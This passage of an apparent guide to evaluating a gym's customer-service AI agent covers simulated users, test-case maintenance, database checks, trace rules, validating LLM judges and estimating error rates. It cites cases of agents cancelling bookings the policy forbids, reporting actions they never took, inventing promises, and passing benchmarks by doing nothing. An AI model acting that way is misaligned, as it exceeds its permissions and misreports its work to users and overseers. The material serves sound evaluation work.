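A simulated user can also follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated user. The customer was the main cause of 62% of the failures with people, while the agent caused 49% of those with the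 simulated user. An agent tested only with simulated members may therefore cope badly with a real one who forgets her membership number and changes the subject.

Existing methods for evaluating simulated users can also miss faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten faults in simulated users, including stopping early, switching language and approving broken work, and applied four existing evaluation methods. Three methods each detected five or six faults, and the fourth detected none. No method detected when the simulated user favoured one agent, and some overall scores rose when the simulated user approved broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but they had designed both the faults and the measures, and the sessions didn't involve customer service.

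Before running its tests, the gym should compare several models as simulated members. *J-tau* tested its candidate user simulators with three agents, one of them deliberately weak. An LLM judge counted the simulated users' errors, and the researchers chose GLM-5.2, which had the lowest error rates with every agent. They also checked for possible favouritism and found that GLM-5.2 didn't make fewer errors when the agent was the same model.

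After each test, a person or program has to compare every message from the simulated member with her instruction. The gym should discard and rerun invalid conversations whether the agent passed or failed. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 conversations, but errors by the simulated member caused 10 of the failures and 5 of the passes. Removing only those 10 failures gives a pass rate of 60/90, or 67%. Removing the 5 passes as well gives 55/85, or 65%. People are more likely to look for such errors after a failure, so without a fixed procedure the score will tend to rise.

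### Keeping the cases valid

A policy change can make a test case wrong. If the gym extends the refund limit from 14 days to 21, all four R3 cases become requests that the agent should grant. The agent would then fail two of them for following the new rule. Correcting the expected behaviour isn't enough, because the gym would have no case left that tests whether the agent refuses a late refund request under R3.

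Storing each payment's age relative to the limit solves both problems. The tempting payment is six days over the limit, the allowed one is four days under it, and the other two fall on the last allowed day and the day after. If the limit is 21 days, a program sets the ages to 27, 17, 21 and 22 days and leaves the expected outcomes unchanged. Each case should also list the rules it depends on, so that a change to R3 flags every case that mentions refunds, including those written for R5. The gym should then run the old agent on the new cases before comparing it with a new agent.

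An LLM judge might help to find outdated cases, but a list of dependencies is more reliable. When Koren and colleagues judged airline cases against the shop's policy and shop cases against the airline's, all three of their policy-based scores fell sharply. But replacing an entire policy is a much bigger change than turning 14 into 21, so the result doesn't show that a judge would notice the new number.

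Cases also lose their value if a model has been trained on them, because it could then reproduce the right answer without applying the rule. Any cases the gym publishes may end up in a later model's training data. The gym can lower the risk by keeping its cases private and checking whether its model supplier is allowed to train on the conversations it sends. Putting a unique string in every file makes leaked copies easier to find, though it can't prevent a model from being trained on them.

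A single gym's test cases are more likely to leak through its own developers, who read the failed cases and adjust the agent's instructions until it passes. On CAR-bench, written advice raised GPT-5.5's score by 35 points on the same tasks the advice was drawn from. The gym should keep some cases that the developers never see. It can also compare scores on old cases with scores on new ones that have the same structure but different names, amounts and limits, much as HANDBOOK.md altered its handbooks. If the agent passes 90% of the old cases and 70% of the new ones, it has probably learned the old cases better than the rules, as long as the new cases are no harder and there are enough of them to rule out chance.

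## Deciding whether an error occurred: database checks, trace rules, LLM judges and people

After running a test case, the gym can use a program that checks the records, a program that checks the log of tool calls, a language model or a person to decide whether the agent passed. Each works from different information.

A *database check* compares the records after the run with the records expected for that case. It may also search the agent's messages for required words or figures. It needs a complete annotated outcome for every case and does not evaluate how the agent reached the result.

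A *trace rule* is a condition that a program tests on the log, such as "no *cancel* call before a *look up member* call". Some trace rules work on any conversation, while others need an annotation from the test case, such as whether the agent should issue a refund.

An LLM judge works from the conversation and the tool calls, and the gym can also give it the policy and the expected behaviour. It doesn't need an annotated outcome, so the gym could use it on conversations with real members too. People can read the same material and apply the labelling guide, but they need several minutes per conversation.

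| Error | Database check | Trace rule | LLM judge or person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction violation | A late refund, but not medical advice | Also a *cancel* call without an earlier lookup | Also medical advice or a missing notice period |
| Procedural deviation | Only if the final records are wrong | Tool calls that are missing or out of order | Also detours in the text, such as questions about the showers |
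| Self-contradiction | No | Only between a tool call and a statement in a form that a program can recognise | Yes, by comparing turns |
| Fabrication | Only if an invented value changes the records | Invented tool arguments; a standard confirmation message without a successful *cancel* call | Also invented rules and promises |

The last column lists what a judge could detect in principle, since it reads the same material a person does, but how much it detects in practice varies widely.

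### Passing by doing nothing

In the gym's tempting case, a member wants a refund for a 20-day-old payment, and the records should not change. An agent that crashes before its first message also leaves them unchanged, so it passes a database check.

This affected τ-bench's scores considerably. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten benchmarks and found that an agent that does nothing would score 38% on τ-bench's airline cases and 6% on its shop cases. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline cases. Repeating each case doesn't reveal the problem, because an agent that does nothing passes the same cases every time, and its pass^k on the airline cases is 38% for any k.

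An agent that prints the entire database scores slightly more, 40% and 9.6%. It also passes cases that require telling the customer something that appears word for word in the database, because τ-bench looks for the required text anywhere in the agent's messages. This kind of search can also accept a reply that negates the required text. If the gym's case requires "40 euros", the reply "I can't find a payment of 40 euros" would match.

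Zhu and colleagues recommend that the expected records cover every acceptable outcome, that the comparison include records the agent should leave alone, and that the expected change be too complex to occur by accident. A refusal case can't meet the last condition because it expects no change, so the gym needs other evidence that the agent dealt with the request. It can require a *look up member* call and an explanation of the refund limit. It can also count the tempting case as passed only if the agent passes the matching case with a 10-day-old payment.

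Later versions of the benchmark partly fixed this. Barres, Dong and colleagues reviewed a simulated run of each older case for τ²-Bench and refined the customer's instructions. They also split the scoring criteria into four kinds: the state of the database, information the agent must give, actions it must take, and conditions written in ordinary language. Requiring an action, such as looking up the ticket before refusing to cancel it, can prevent an agent from passing by doing nothing. An agent that does nothing still passes a case that checks only the database and expects no change to it.

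A database check can also miss a transfer to a human. *SENTINEL* (2026), a method for generating training tasks, uses a similar scoring rule and states in its instructions for reviewing tasks that such a transfer doesn't affect the score. The same applies to R5 at the gym, since directing a member to staff doesn't change any records.

For τ³-Bench, Sierra added fixes that benchmark users had suggested for the airline, shop and telecom cases. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts changes to 29 of the 50 airline cases, including all seven whose problems it had traced to ambiguous policy clauses. The fixes to those seven changed the customer's instructions or the expected actions, but not the policy. Two of these cases depend on the same clause, yet the expected outcome now allows a workaround in one and rules it out in the other. The study recommends clarifying the clause, which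 would also settle future cases.

### Four scoring methods on the same runs

Im compared database checks, LLM judges, a simple trace rule and people on τ²-Bench. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini attempted 90 airline and shop cases repeatedly, producing 2,160 runs. In one run, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The database check failed the run, but the LLM judge passed it.

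The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, received the customer's instructions, the conversation and the tool calls, but not the policy or the expected outcome. It assessed every run twice and gave the same verdict both times for 98.2% of them, but agreed with the database check on only 56.2%. Testing only the judge's consistency would not have revealed this disagreement. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the database check failed, and failed only 17 that the database check passed.

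To find out which method was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any method's verdict. They recorded whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about changing the records. In 11 runs, the agent had made a change when it should have made none. The judge passed all 11. Im had shortened long conversations to fit a limit, but the judge still passed 10 of the 11 when given the full conversations.

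Im then tried two stronger judges, with and without the policy. All the judges in this table read the full conversations. The last column is an estimate for all 2,160 runs.

| Method | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct runs failed, of 55 | Agreement with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 | 61.5% |
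| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 | 58.0% |
| Trace rule | 0 | 2 | 76.6% |
| Database check | 0 | 9 | 81.8% |

The policy made almost no difference to the weaker judges. It made GPT-5.6 Sol so strict that the model caught every forbidden change but also marked as failures 40 of the 55 runs in which people had found nothing wrong.

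The trace rule uses no language model. It compares whether the annotated solution changes the records with whether the agent changed them, and fails the run if the two differ. But its perfect score on the forbidden changes was close to guaranteed. A run counted among the 11 only if people judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change not expected in that case, and the rule tests for that second condition.

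A fairer comparison uses all 53 runs in which people judged the agent's decision about a change to be wrong, including those in which it failed to make a required change or made the wrong one. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the database check caught 40. The rule raises few false alarms, but it missed 29 of the 53 runs. In 25 of those 29, the case required a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

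It also needs an annotated answer for every case. Im suggests that a company could instead specify which types of request should lead to a change. At the gym, "refund request" would be too broad a type because the right answer depends on the payment date, but a program could work out the answer from the record. Such a program would not detect a false statement. For example, an agent that correctly declines a refund and then promises a call from staff within 48 hours passes both the trace rule and the database check.

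None of the methods judged policy compliance well. The database check, the trace rule and GPT-4.1 mini (with or without the policy) agreed with the human judges on 60% to 67% of runs. Im estimates that answering "compliant" for every run would give 69% agreement.

The two people also struggled with this question. They agreed on 65% of the runs at first, then met and decided to call a run compliant if its final state complied, regardless of missteps the agent had corrected. After judging the runs again, they agreed on 74%, but kappa was only 0.31.

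This narrower question may partly explain GPT-5.6 Sol's strictness. A judge that applies every line of the policy will fail a run for a breach that the annotators agreed to ignore, so some of the 40 runs may contain real breaches.

### Automatically written checks

Writing an expected outcome for each case takes time, but a language model can do part of the work. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write a scoring program for each of 58 τ²-Bench cases. The model received the case and the starting records but no example solution. Each program compared the records before and after a run and read the messages.

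The programs' verdicts agreed with the official ones at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.16 to 0.73 for programs that the same model wrote with seven general coding tools. Zhang and colleagues developed their method on these cases, so agreement may be lower on new ones.

One of their instructions would suit the gym. When the records and the agent's messages both bear on a requirement, the program relies on the records, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. It uses the messages only for what the records can't show. If neither can establish whether the agent met a requirement, the program has to mark it as unchecked, so that the model doesn't invent a test for it.

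### How EVA-Bench developed its judges

LLM judges can do much better than those in Im's study. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents on 213 scenarios in airline service, human resources and IT support. They compared four LLM judges with people, and kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.85. The judges covered faithfulness, conversation progress, brevity of replies and accuracy of the spoken audio.

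Bogavelli and colleagues developed the judges in five stages:

1. They defined what each judge should measure, with a rating scale and a list of specific failures.
2. They wrote a prompt from that definition.
3. They collected conversations and had models write others that contained particular failures. Three leading models rated each one. If all three agreed, their rating became the correct answer, and otherwise a person decided.
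4. They read the judges' explanations where the ratings differed, found ambiguities in the prompt and revised it.
5. They compared candidate models on these conversations and chose one for each judge. For faithfulness, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct rating in 84% of 137 conversations, compared with 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71% for GPT-5.2.

They then tested each finished judge on 63 new conversations that two linguists had also rated.

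The faithfulness judge looks for five kinds of failure and is told to put each problem under only one of them.

| Failure in EVA-Bench | Example at the gym desk |
| --- | --- |
| Invented tool value | The agent looks up a membership number that nobody gave it |
| Misreported tool result | The record shows 40 euros and the agent writes 50 |
| Policy violation | The agent cancels without stating the notice period |
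| Failure to clarify | A member with two recent payments asks for "my payment" back, and the agent picks one |
| Any other unsupported statement | The agent promises a call from staff within 48 hours |

The judge rates each of the five kinds of failure 3 if it finds no problem, 2 for a minor or doubtful one, and 1 for a clear failure that matters to the user. The lowest rating is the conversation's rating, so four good ratings can't compensate for a serious invention. The five kinds don't include contradictions between the agent's own statements, so the gym would have to add a rating for them.

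A conversation passes on faithfulness if it is rated at least 2. Across the 12 systems tested, 56% of conversations passed, but only 24% would have passed if the mark had been 3. The gym could set a separate pass mark for each rule. For example, it might pass a slightly inaccurate summary rated 2 but fail any agent that discusses an account without identifying the member.

To pass on accuracy as a whole, a conversation has to meet three conditions at once:

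pass = (final database as expected) and (faithfulness rating ≥ 2) and (at least 95% of rated turns spoken correctly)

A database check alone can miss many failures. GPT-Realtime-1.5 reached the expected database state in 74% of its conversations but met all three conditions in only 47%. In 27% of conversations, it completed the task but made a serious faithfulness error, spoke too many turns incorrectly, or both.

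A gym that handles only text can drop the third condition and add its own trace rules. It should still require a lookup, because an agent that does nothing makes no false statements and would pass a refusal case on the first two conditions. EVA-Bench similarly checks separately that the agent authenticated the caller as expected, and accepts any valid method.

### Why the two studies differ

Several differences could explain why EVA-Bench's judges agreed with people so much more often than Im's did. Im asked the judge for one verdict on the whole run, whereas EVA-Bench asks its faithfulness judge narrower questions and uses a program to decide whether the agent completed the task. Bogavelli and colleagues also revised their prompts using labelled examples, while Im used a fixed prompt to reproduce the common practice of giving a judge a transcript and asking whether the agent succeeded. Model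 strength can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol also did poorly with Im's prompt once it had the policy.

The human labels were also collected differently. Im's annotators did not see any judge's verdict. For three of EVA-Bench's four measures, including faithfulness, the linguists saw the outputs of three candidate judges but did not know which model had produced each one. Bogavelli and colleagues explain that people had trouble finding subtle errors in long transcripts without this help, and that the linguists checked the judges' reasoning against the transcript.

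Even so, seeing the outputs may have made the linguists more likely to agree with the judge. On faithfulness, kappa was 0.84 between the judge and the linguists but 0.74 between the two linguists. The judge's kappa was lowest, at 0.78, on the spoken audio, which the linguists rated without seeing any judge's output. A kappa of 0.78 is still high, but comparing audio with a text is a different task from finding a policy violation.

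The results are also closer than they look, because kappa and percentage agreement are different measures. With only 63 conversations, the judge's kappa for faithfulness could plausibly lie between 0.73 and 0.92. The gym can reasonably expect a narrow, well-tested question to help, but it shouldn't expect a kappa of 0.84 from its own judge.

### Judges for different kinds of error

Two studies from late 2026 tested how well models detect particular kinds of hallucination. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese. For its agent part, the researchers took recorded runs and inserted one of three errors: the agent acts on an invented premise, calls a tool with invented or misplaced values, or misreads a tool's result. The gym's agent, for example, might assume that a member qualifies for an exception, look up the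 wrong number, or read 40 euros as 50.

Fourteen models then judged whether each run contained an error. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, and guessing would score about 50% on this balanced set. GPT-5.4 scored highest in English, with 72%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest in Chinese, with 65%. The other 13 models scored between 46% and 55% in Chinese, hardly better than guessing. The English and Chinese sets came from different source data, so language may not be the only reason for the gap. A gym in Germany should still validate its judge on German conversations.

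Qiu and colleagues report that models that detected these inserted errors well also tended to detect natural ones well. Training on inserted errors was less useful. After training on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered examples, two small models improved on HaluCheck but got worse on outside tests of agent runs and English text.

The second study, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), used text without tool calls. It compared GPT-6 Sol with five *decision models*, which return one of a fixed set of verdicts with a probability and no explanation. The 9,852 items covered five types of hallucination from Huang and colleagues' survey. The scores are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of errors caught and the share of error-free items passed, so guessing would again score 50%.

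| Type of hallucination | Closest category at the gym | Best decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicts a known fact | None (factuality) | 78.9% | 81.6% |
| Invents a fact | None (factuality) | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Conflicts with the source or lacks support in it | Fabrication | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | Self-contradiction | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Breaks an instruction | Instruction violation | 71.1% | 78.9% |

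The decision models were much cheaper. Checking all 2,675 items of the third type cost about $11 with GPT-6 Sol and 9 cents with *pplx*, the cheapest of the five. But the decision models lagged most on instructions and self-contradictions, which matter a great deal at the gym desk. The types came from different datasets, which may explain part of the variation between them.

Equal scores can hide opposite mistakes. On the third type, *pplx* and GPT-6 Sol both scored 82.7%. *Pplx* missed 31.5% of the errors and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the error-free texts, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%. Suppose 50 of 1,000 gym conversations contain a fabrication and the judges perform as they did in the study:

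| Judge | Fabrications caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Pplx* | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 274 |

If staff review every flagged conversation, they read 64 with *pplx*, which misses 16 fabrications, or 321 with GPT-6 Sol, which misses 3. Liu, Xue and colleagues therefore advise choosing a judge for each type of error and reporting misses and false alarms separately.

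They also found that a judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. GPT-6 Sol gave its own verdict a probability of at least 90% in 69% of the cases it got wrong. The gym would miss most of GPT-6 Sol's mistakes if people reviewed only the verdicts with low stated confidence.

### Validating a judge on the gym's own cases

Judges vary so much with the question, the model and the type of error that published results can't tell the gym how good its own judge is. It can find out as follows:

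1. **Give the judge only what programs can't decide.** The database check and the trace rules settle whether a refund went through and whether a lookup came before it. The judge can then answer one question per category, such as "Does the agent state anything about the gym, the member's case or its own actions that nothing in the task context supports?" It should receive the policy, all the tool results and the expected behaviour, and quote the passage it objects to.
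2. **Collect conversations that contain enough errors.** A random sample may include hardly any self-contradictions. The gym can add conversations from its hardest test cases, as long as it records how it chose them. The errors should mostly be ones that the agent made without being told to.
3. **Have two people label the conversations first.** They follow the labelling guide, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and keep their separate labels for step 7.
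4. **Split the conversations by test case.** If two runs of the same case end up on opposite sides of the split, the gym may tune the judge's prompt to that case and then test it on nearly the same conversation. One half is for revising the prompt, and the other stays untouched until the end.
5. **Try runs with known answers.** Zhang and colleagues test scoring programs with an empty run and with a run that lacks its last change to the database. The gym can add a polite conversation that ends in a forbidden refund, a cancellation that the agent reports but never makes, and a correct refusal in unusual words. The complete scoring procedure, including the programs, should fail the first four and pass the last. The gym should also switch off one check at a time. If none of the verdicts change, no run tests that check.
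6. **Revise the prompt, then freeze it.** The gym reads the disagreements in the first half and clarifies the question where the judge has misunderstood it. It then runs the judge once on the second half. If it changes the prompt after seeing those results, it needs new conversations for the final test.
7. **Count misses and false alarms for each category.** The gym should compare the judge with the two people's agreement with each other, and with a judge that never reports an error.

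Suppose the second half contains 100 conversations, 20 of them with a fabrication. The judge flags 17 of these 20 and 8 of the other 80:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | 17 | 3 |
| No fabrication | 8 | 72 |

The judge is right about 89 of the 100 conversations, but a judge that never reported a fabrication would be right about 80. It is more useful to know that this judge catches 85% of fabrications and raises false alarms on 10% of the other conversations. With only 20 fabrications in the sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 64% and 95%. If the gym needs a more precise figure, it should label more conversations that contain fabrications, because error-free ones don't affect this estimate.

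Whether such a judge is good enough depends on what it is used for. The gym could use it to pick out conversations for staff to read, as long as staff also read a random sample of the ones it passes. Because a single missed error in medical advice could injure a member, the manager may prefer to have people read every test conversation that mentions an injury.

The gym has to repeat the final test when it changes the judge's model, the prompt or the policy. It should also repeat the test when it replaces the agent, because the new agent may make errors that the labelled conversations don't contain. It can keep the old conversations for comparing judges, but it needs labelled conversations from the new agent to find out whether the judge still catches the agent's mistakes.

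## From counted errors to an error rate one can rely on

Once the gym trusts its checks, it can count errors, but the rate it reports depends on what it divides the count by. Say last month's log contains 1,000 conversations with 6,000 messages from the agent. In 40 of the conversations, a member asked for a refund after the 14 days had passed, and the agent paid 10 of them. The same ten errors give three rates:

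| Denominator | Calculation | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages from the agent | 10 / 6,000 | 0.17% |
| Conversations | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Occasions on which R3 forbade a refund | 10 / 40 | 25% |

The rate per message is the least useful. If the manager tells the agent to write shorter messages and it sends 12,000 of them, the rate halves, but the gym loses just as much money. The manager can use the rate per conversation to predict repair work, but that rate depends on what members ask for. In a month with 80 late requests, it would double to 2% even if the agent behaved as before.

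The rate per occasion would stay at 25%, so it is the best for comparing two months or two versions of the agent. It also takes the most work, because someone has to define and find the occasions. If a member asks three times about the same payment, that should probably count as one occasion. An agent can invent something at any moment, so fabrications have no obvious occasions, and the gym can report them per conversation instead.

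Rates whose denominators count different things shouldn't be combined. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic quality check on their company's food-ordering agent. The check caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch of conversations and 0 of 23 individual defects in another. They declined to combine these into a single catch rate because a recurring problem and an individual defect are different units.

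### Success on every attempt

Running each test case only once gives an unstable score. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, across 60,000 runs by coding agents, single-attempt scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt counted. Repeating each case gives a steadier average and shows whether the agent handles the case consistently.

Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* for this purpose in τ-bench. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same test case, averaged over the cases. If the agent passes c of n attempts at a case, the estimate is

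pass^k = average over cases of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes.

Suppose the gym's agent passes the tempting refund case in 6 of 8 attempts. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the single-attempt rate of 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32 instead. This shortcut overestimates on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the result more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

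A similar-looking measure, *pass@k*, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. The two measures start from the same value and move apart:

| k | Success in all k attempts (pass^k) | Success in at least one (pass@k) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

Pass@k counts a task as passed if any of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep the one that works. A gym member gets only one conversation, so the gym can't pick the best of several attempts afterwards. CAR-bench therefore uses pass^3 for its strict scores, counting a task as passed only if all three attempts succeed.

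Pass^k shows how an agent's failures are distributed across cases, not the share of members it fails, which is still 25% in this example. An agent that always passes three cases out of four and always fails the other has a pass^4 of 0.75, while one that passes each case 75% of the time has a pass^4 of about 0.32. Both fail 25% of attempts, but a developer can repair the first agent by studying the one case it fails.

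The figure also shows how quickly small error rates add up. If the agent correctly declines 98% of late refund requests and 40 members each make one in a month, the probability that it declines all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%.

### How consistent agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 verified airline cases from τ-bench and 165 research tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and changed the format of the data the tools returned.

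Their measure of outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each attempt but in a different order. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when the same request was phrased differently.

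Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. This is partly because their overall score averages consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence, and two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum for most models. Consistency also includes variation in cost and in the path to the answer, which may not matter to a gym member who gets the right refund.

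They kept rule violations out of the overall score, because an average can hide a rare but serious failure, and separately reported the share of runs without a violation and the severity of the violations. The most capable recent models broke the fewest rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. GPT-4o identified the violations, so these results depend on its accuracy.

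More recent models are still less consistent than their single-attempt scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The study sampled six answers to each question to estimate how often a model would be right in all 16 attempts at a family, four per variant.

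The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They averaged only 85.8% on the strict measure. These are the results for four of the 18 models:

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts at a family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
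| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

For the stronger models, repeating a question lowered scores only slightly, and most of the drop came from requiring success on all four variants. Independent failures would produce much of that drop. If Claude Opus 5.5 had an independent 87.8% chance of passing each variant, it would pass all four 59% of the time, close to the measured 63.0%. Refusals, which count as failures, account for another 4.4 points of its shortfall. Failing one variant is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail the others.

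Most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which the gym's agent never has to do. Still, the result suggests that the gym will learn more from several variants of its refund case, with different dates and wording, than from running one version many times.

### When no errors appear

If the agent makes no errors in testing, its true error rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the probability of n independent conversations without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

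p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean conversations, the rate could still be as high as 1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts the exact requirement at 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

The choice of denominator matters here too. If members asked for a late refund in only 12 of the 300 conversations, the exact bound for R3 is 22%, because the agent had no opportunity to break it in the other 288.

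The bound also assumes that the checks would have found an error. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects. In one batch of 100 conversations from Zhang, Wang and Lei's ordering agent, the automatic check failed none, but people found 23 defects. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed test condition. A language model also commented on the conversations, and in a later set it noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220, but its comments didn't affect the verdict.

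### Repeated runs are worth less than new cases

The 300 clean conversations might consist of 30 test cases run 10 times each. These aren't 300 independent trials, because an agent that passes a case once is likely to pass it again. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same warning about invoices that share a supplier's template.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one case are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different cases, and 1 if every run of a case has the same result. Trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment face the same problem, and *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* gives the usual adjustment, the *design effect*:

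design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per case. With 10 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs are equivalent to about 300 / 5.5 = 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. This is an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the probability of observing no errors.

The gym can't estimate ρ from a clean record, since all the results are the same, so it has to use a value from other studies. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and 0.50 to 0.71 on a test of document retrieval, with most models run 64 times per question. Values of ρ from 0.30 to 0.77 would put the gym's bound between about 4% and 8%. Those models and tasks differ from the gym's, so it would be safer to report the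 whole range than to assume a ρ of 0.5.

For a fixed number of runs, more cases with fewer repeats give a more precise average. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if results differ much more between cases than between repeated runs, running 100 cases 4 times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running 10 cases 40 times each. But the gym needs at least four runs per case to estimate pass^4, so it could divide its 300 runs among 75 cases. If no run had an error, this would lower the upper bound on the error rate to about 2.5%, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same case.

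### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When errors do appear, an LLM judge will miss some and raise false alarms about others. Let *sensitivity* be the share of conversations with an error that the judge flags, and *specificity* the share of error-free conversations that it passes. The gym can estimate both from the conversations people labelled to validate the judge. The corrected error rate is

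corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 12% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 conversations, about 93 contain an error. The judge flags 75 of these and 45 error-free conversations, 120 in total.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978, and adds a confidence interval. The paper counts correct answers instead of errors, so sensitivity and specificity swap places. The interval includes uncertainty about both the judge and the agent. If the gym had estimated the judge's sensitivity from 50 conversations with an error and its specificity from 200 without one, the interval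 around 9.3% would run from about 4% to 14%.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because false alarms can occur in the 91% of conversations that are error-free. To narrow the interval, the gym should mainly label more error-free conversations.

The formula also treats the 1,000 conversations as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs of review comments. The gym could likewise resample whole test cases, keeping all runs of a case together.

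*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected error rate becomes unstable when the judge is so poor that its sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1. If the sum is 1.05, one extra percentage point in the observed rate raises the corrected rate by 20 points. If the judge flags a smaller share of conversations than its false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. If it flags none, as in the ordering agent's batch with 23 defects, the formula cannot give a positive rate.

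### From hard cases to real use

Even a perfectly measured 9.3% applies only to the test cases, and the gym wrote many of those to provoke errors. Benchmarks commonly select cases this way. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial group had failed it, so their scores don't show how often models fail easy questions in general.

To estimate the error rate in use, the gym can sort its test conversations by situation, correct the rate for each one, and weight it by how often that situation occurs with real members:

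rate in use = Σ (share of real conversations × error rate in that situation)

Suppose the 1,000 test conversations behind the 9.3% break down like this:

| Situation | Share of tests | Error rate in tests | Share of real conversations | Contribution to the rate in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late refund request | 40% | 16% | 4% | 0.64 points |
| Cancellation | 30% | 8% | 20% | 1.60 points |
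| Refund within the limit | 20% | 2% | 6% | 0.12 points |
| Anything else | 10% | 1% | 70% | 0.70 points |
| Total | 100% | 9.3% | 100% | 3.1% |

The estimated error rate in real use is 3.1%, a third of the rate in the tests. The weights also change the priorities. The agent makes errors twice as often on late refunds as on cancellations, but cancellations account for more than twice as many errors in real use.

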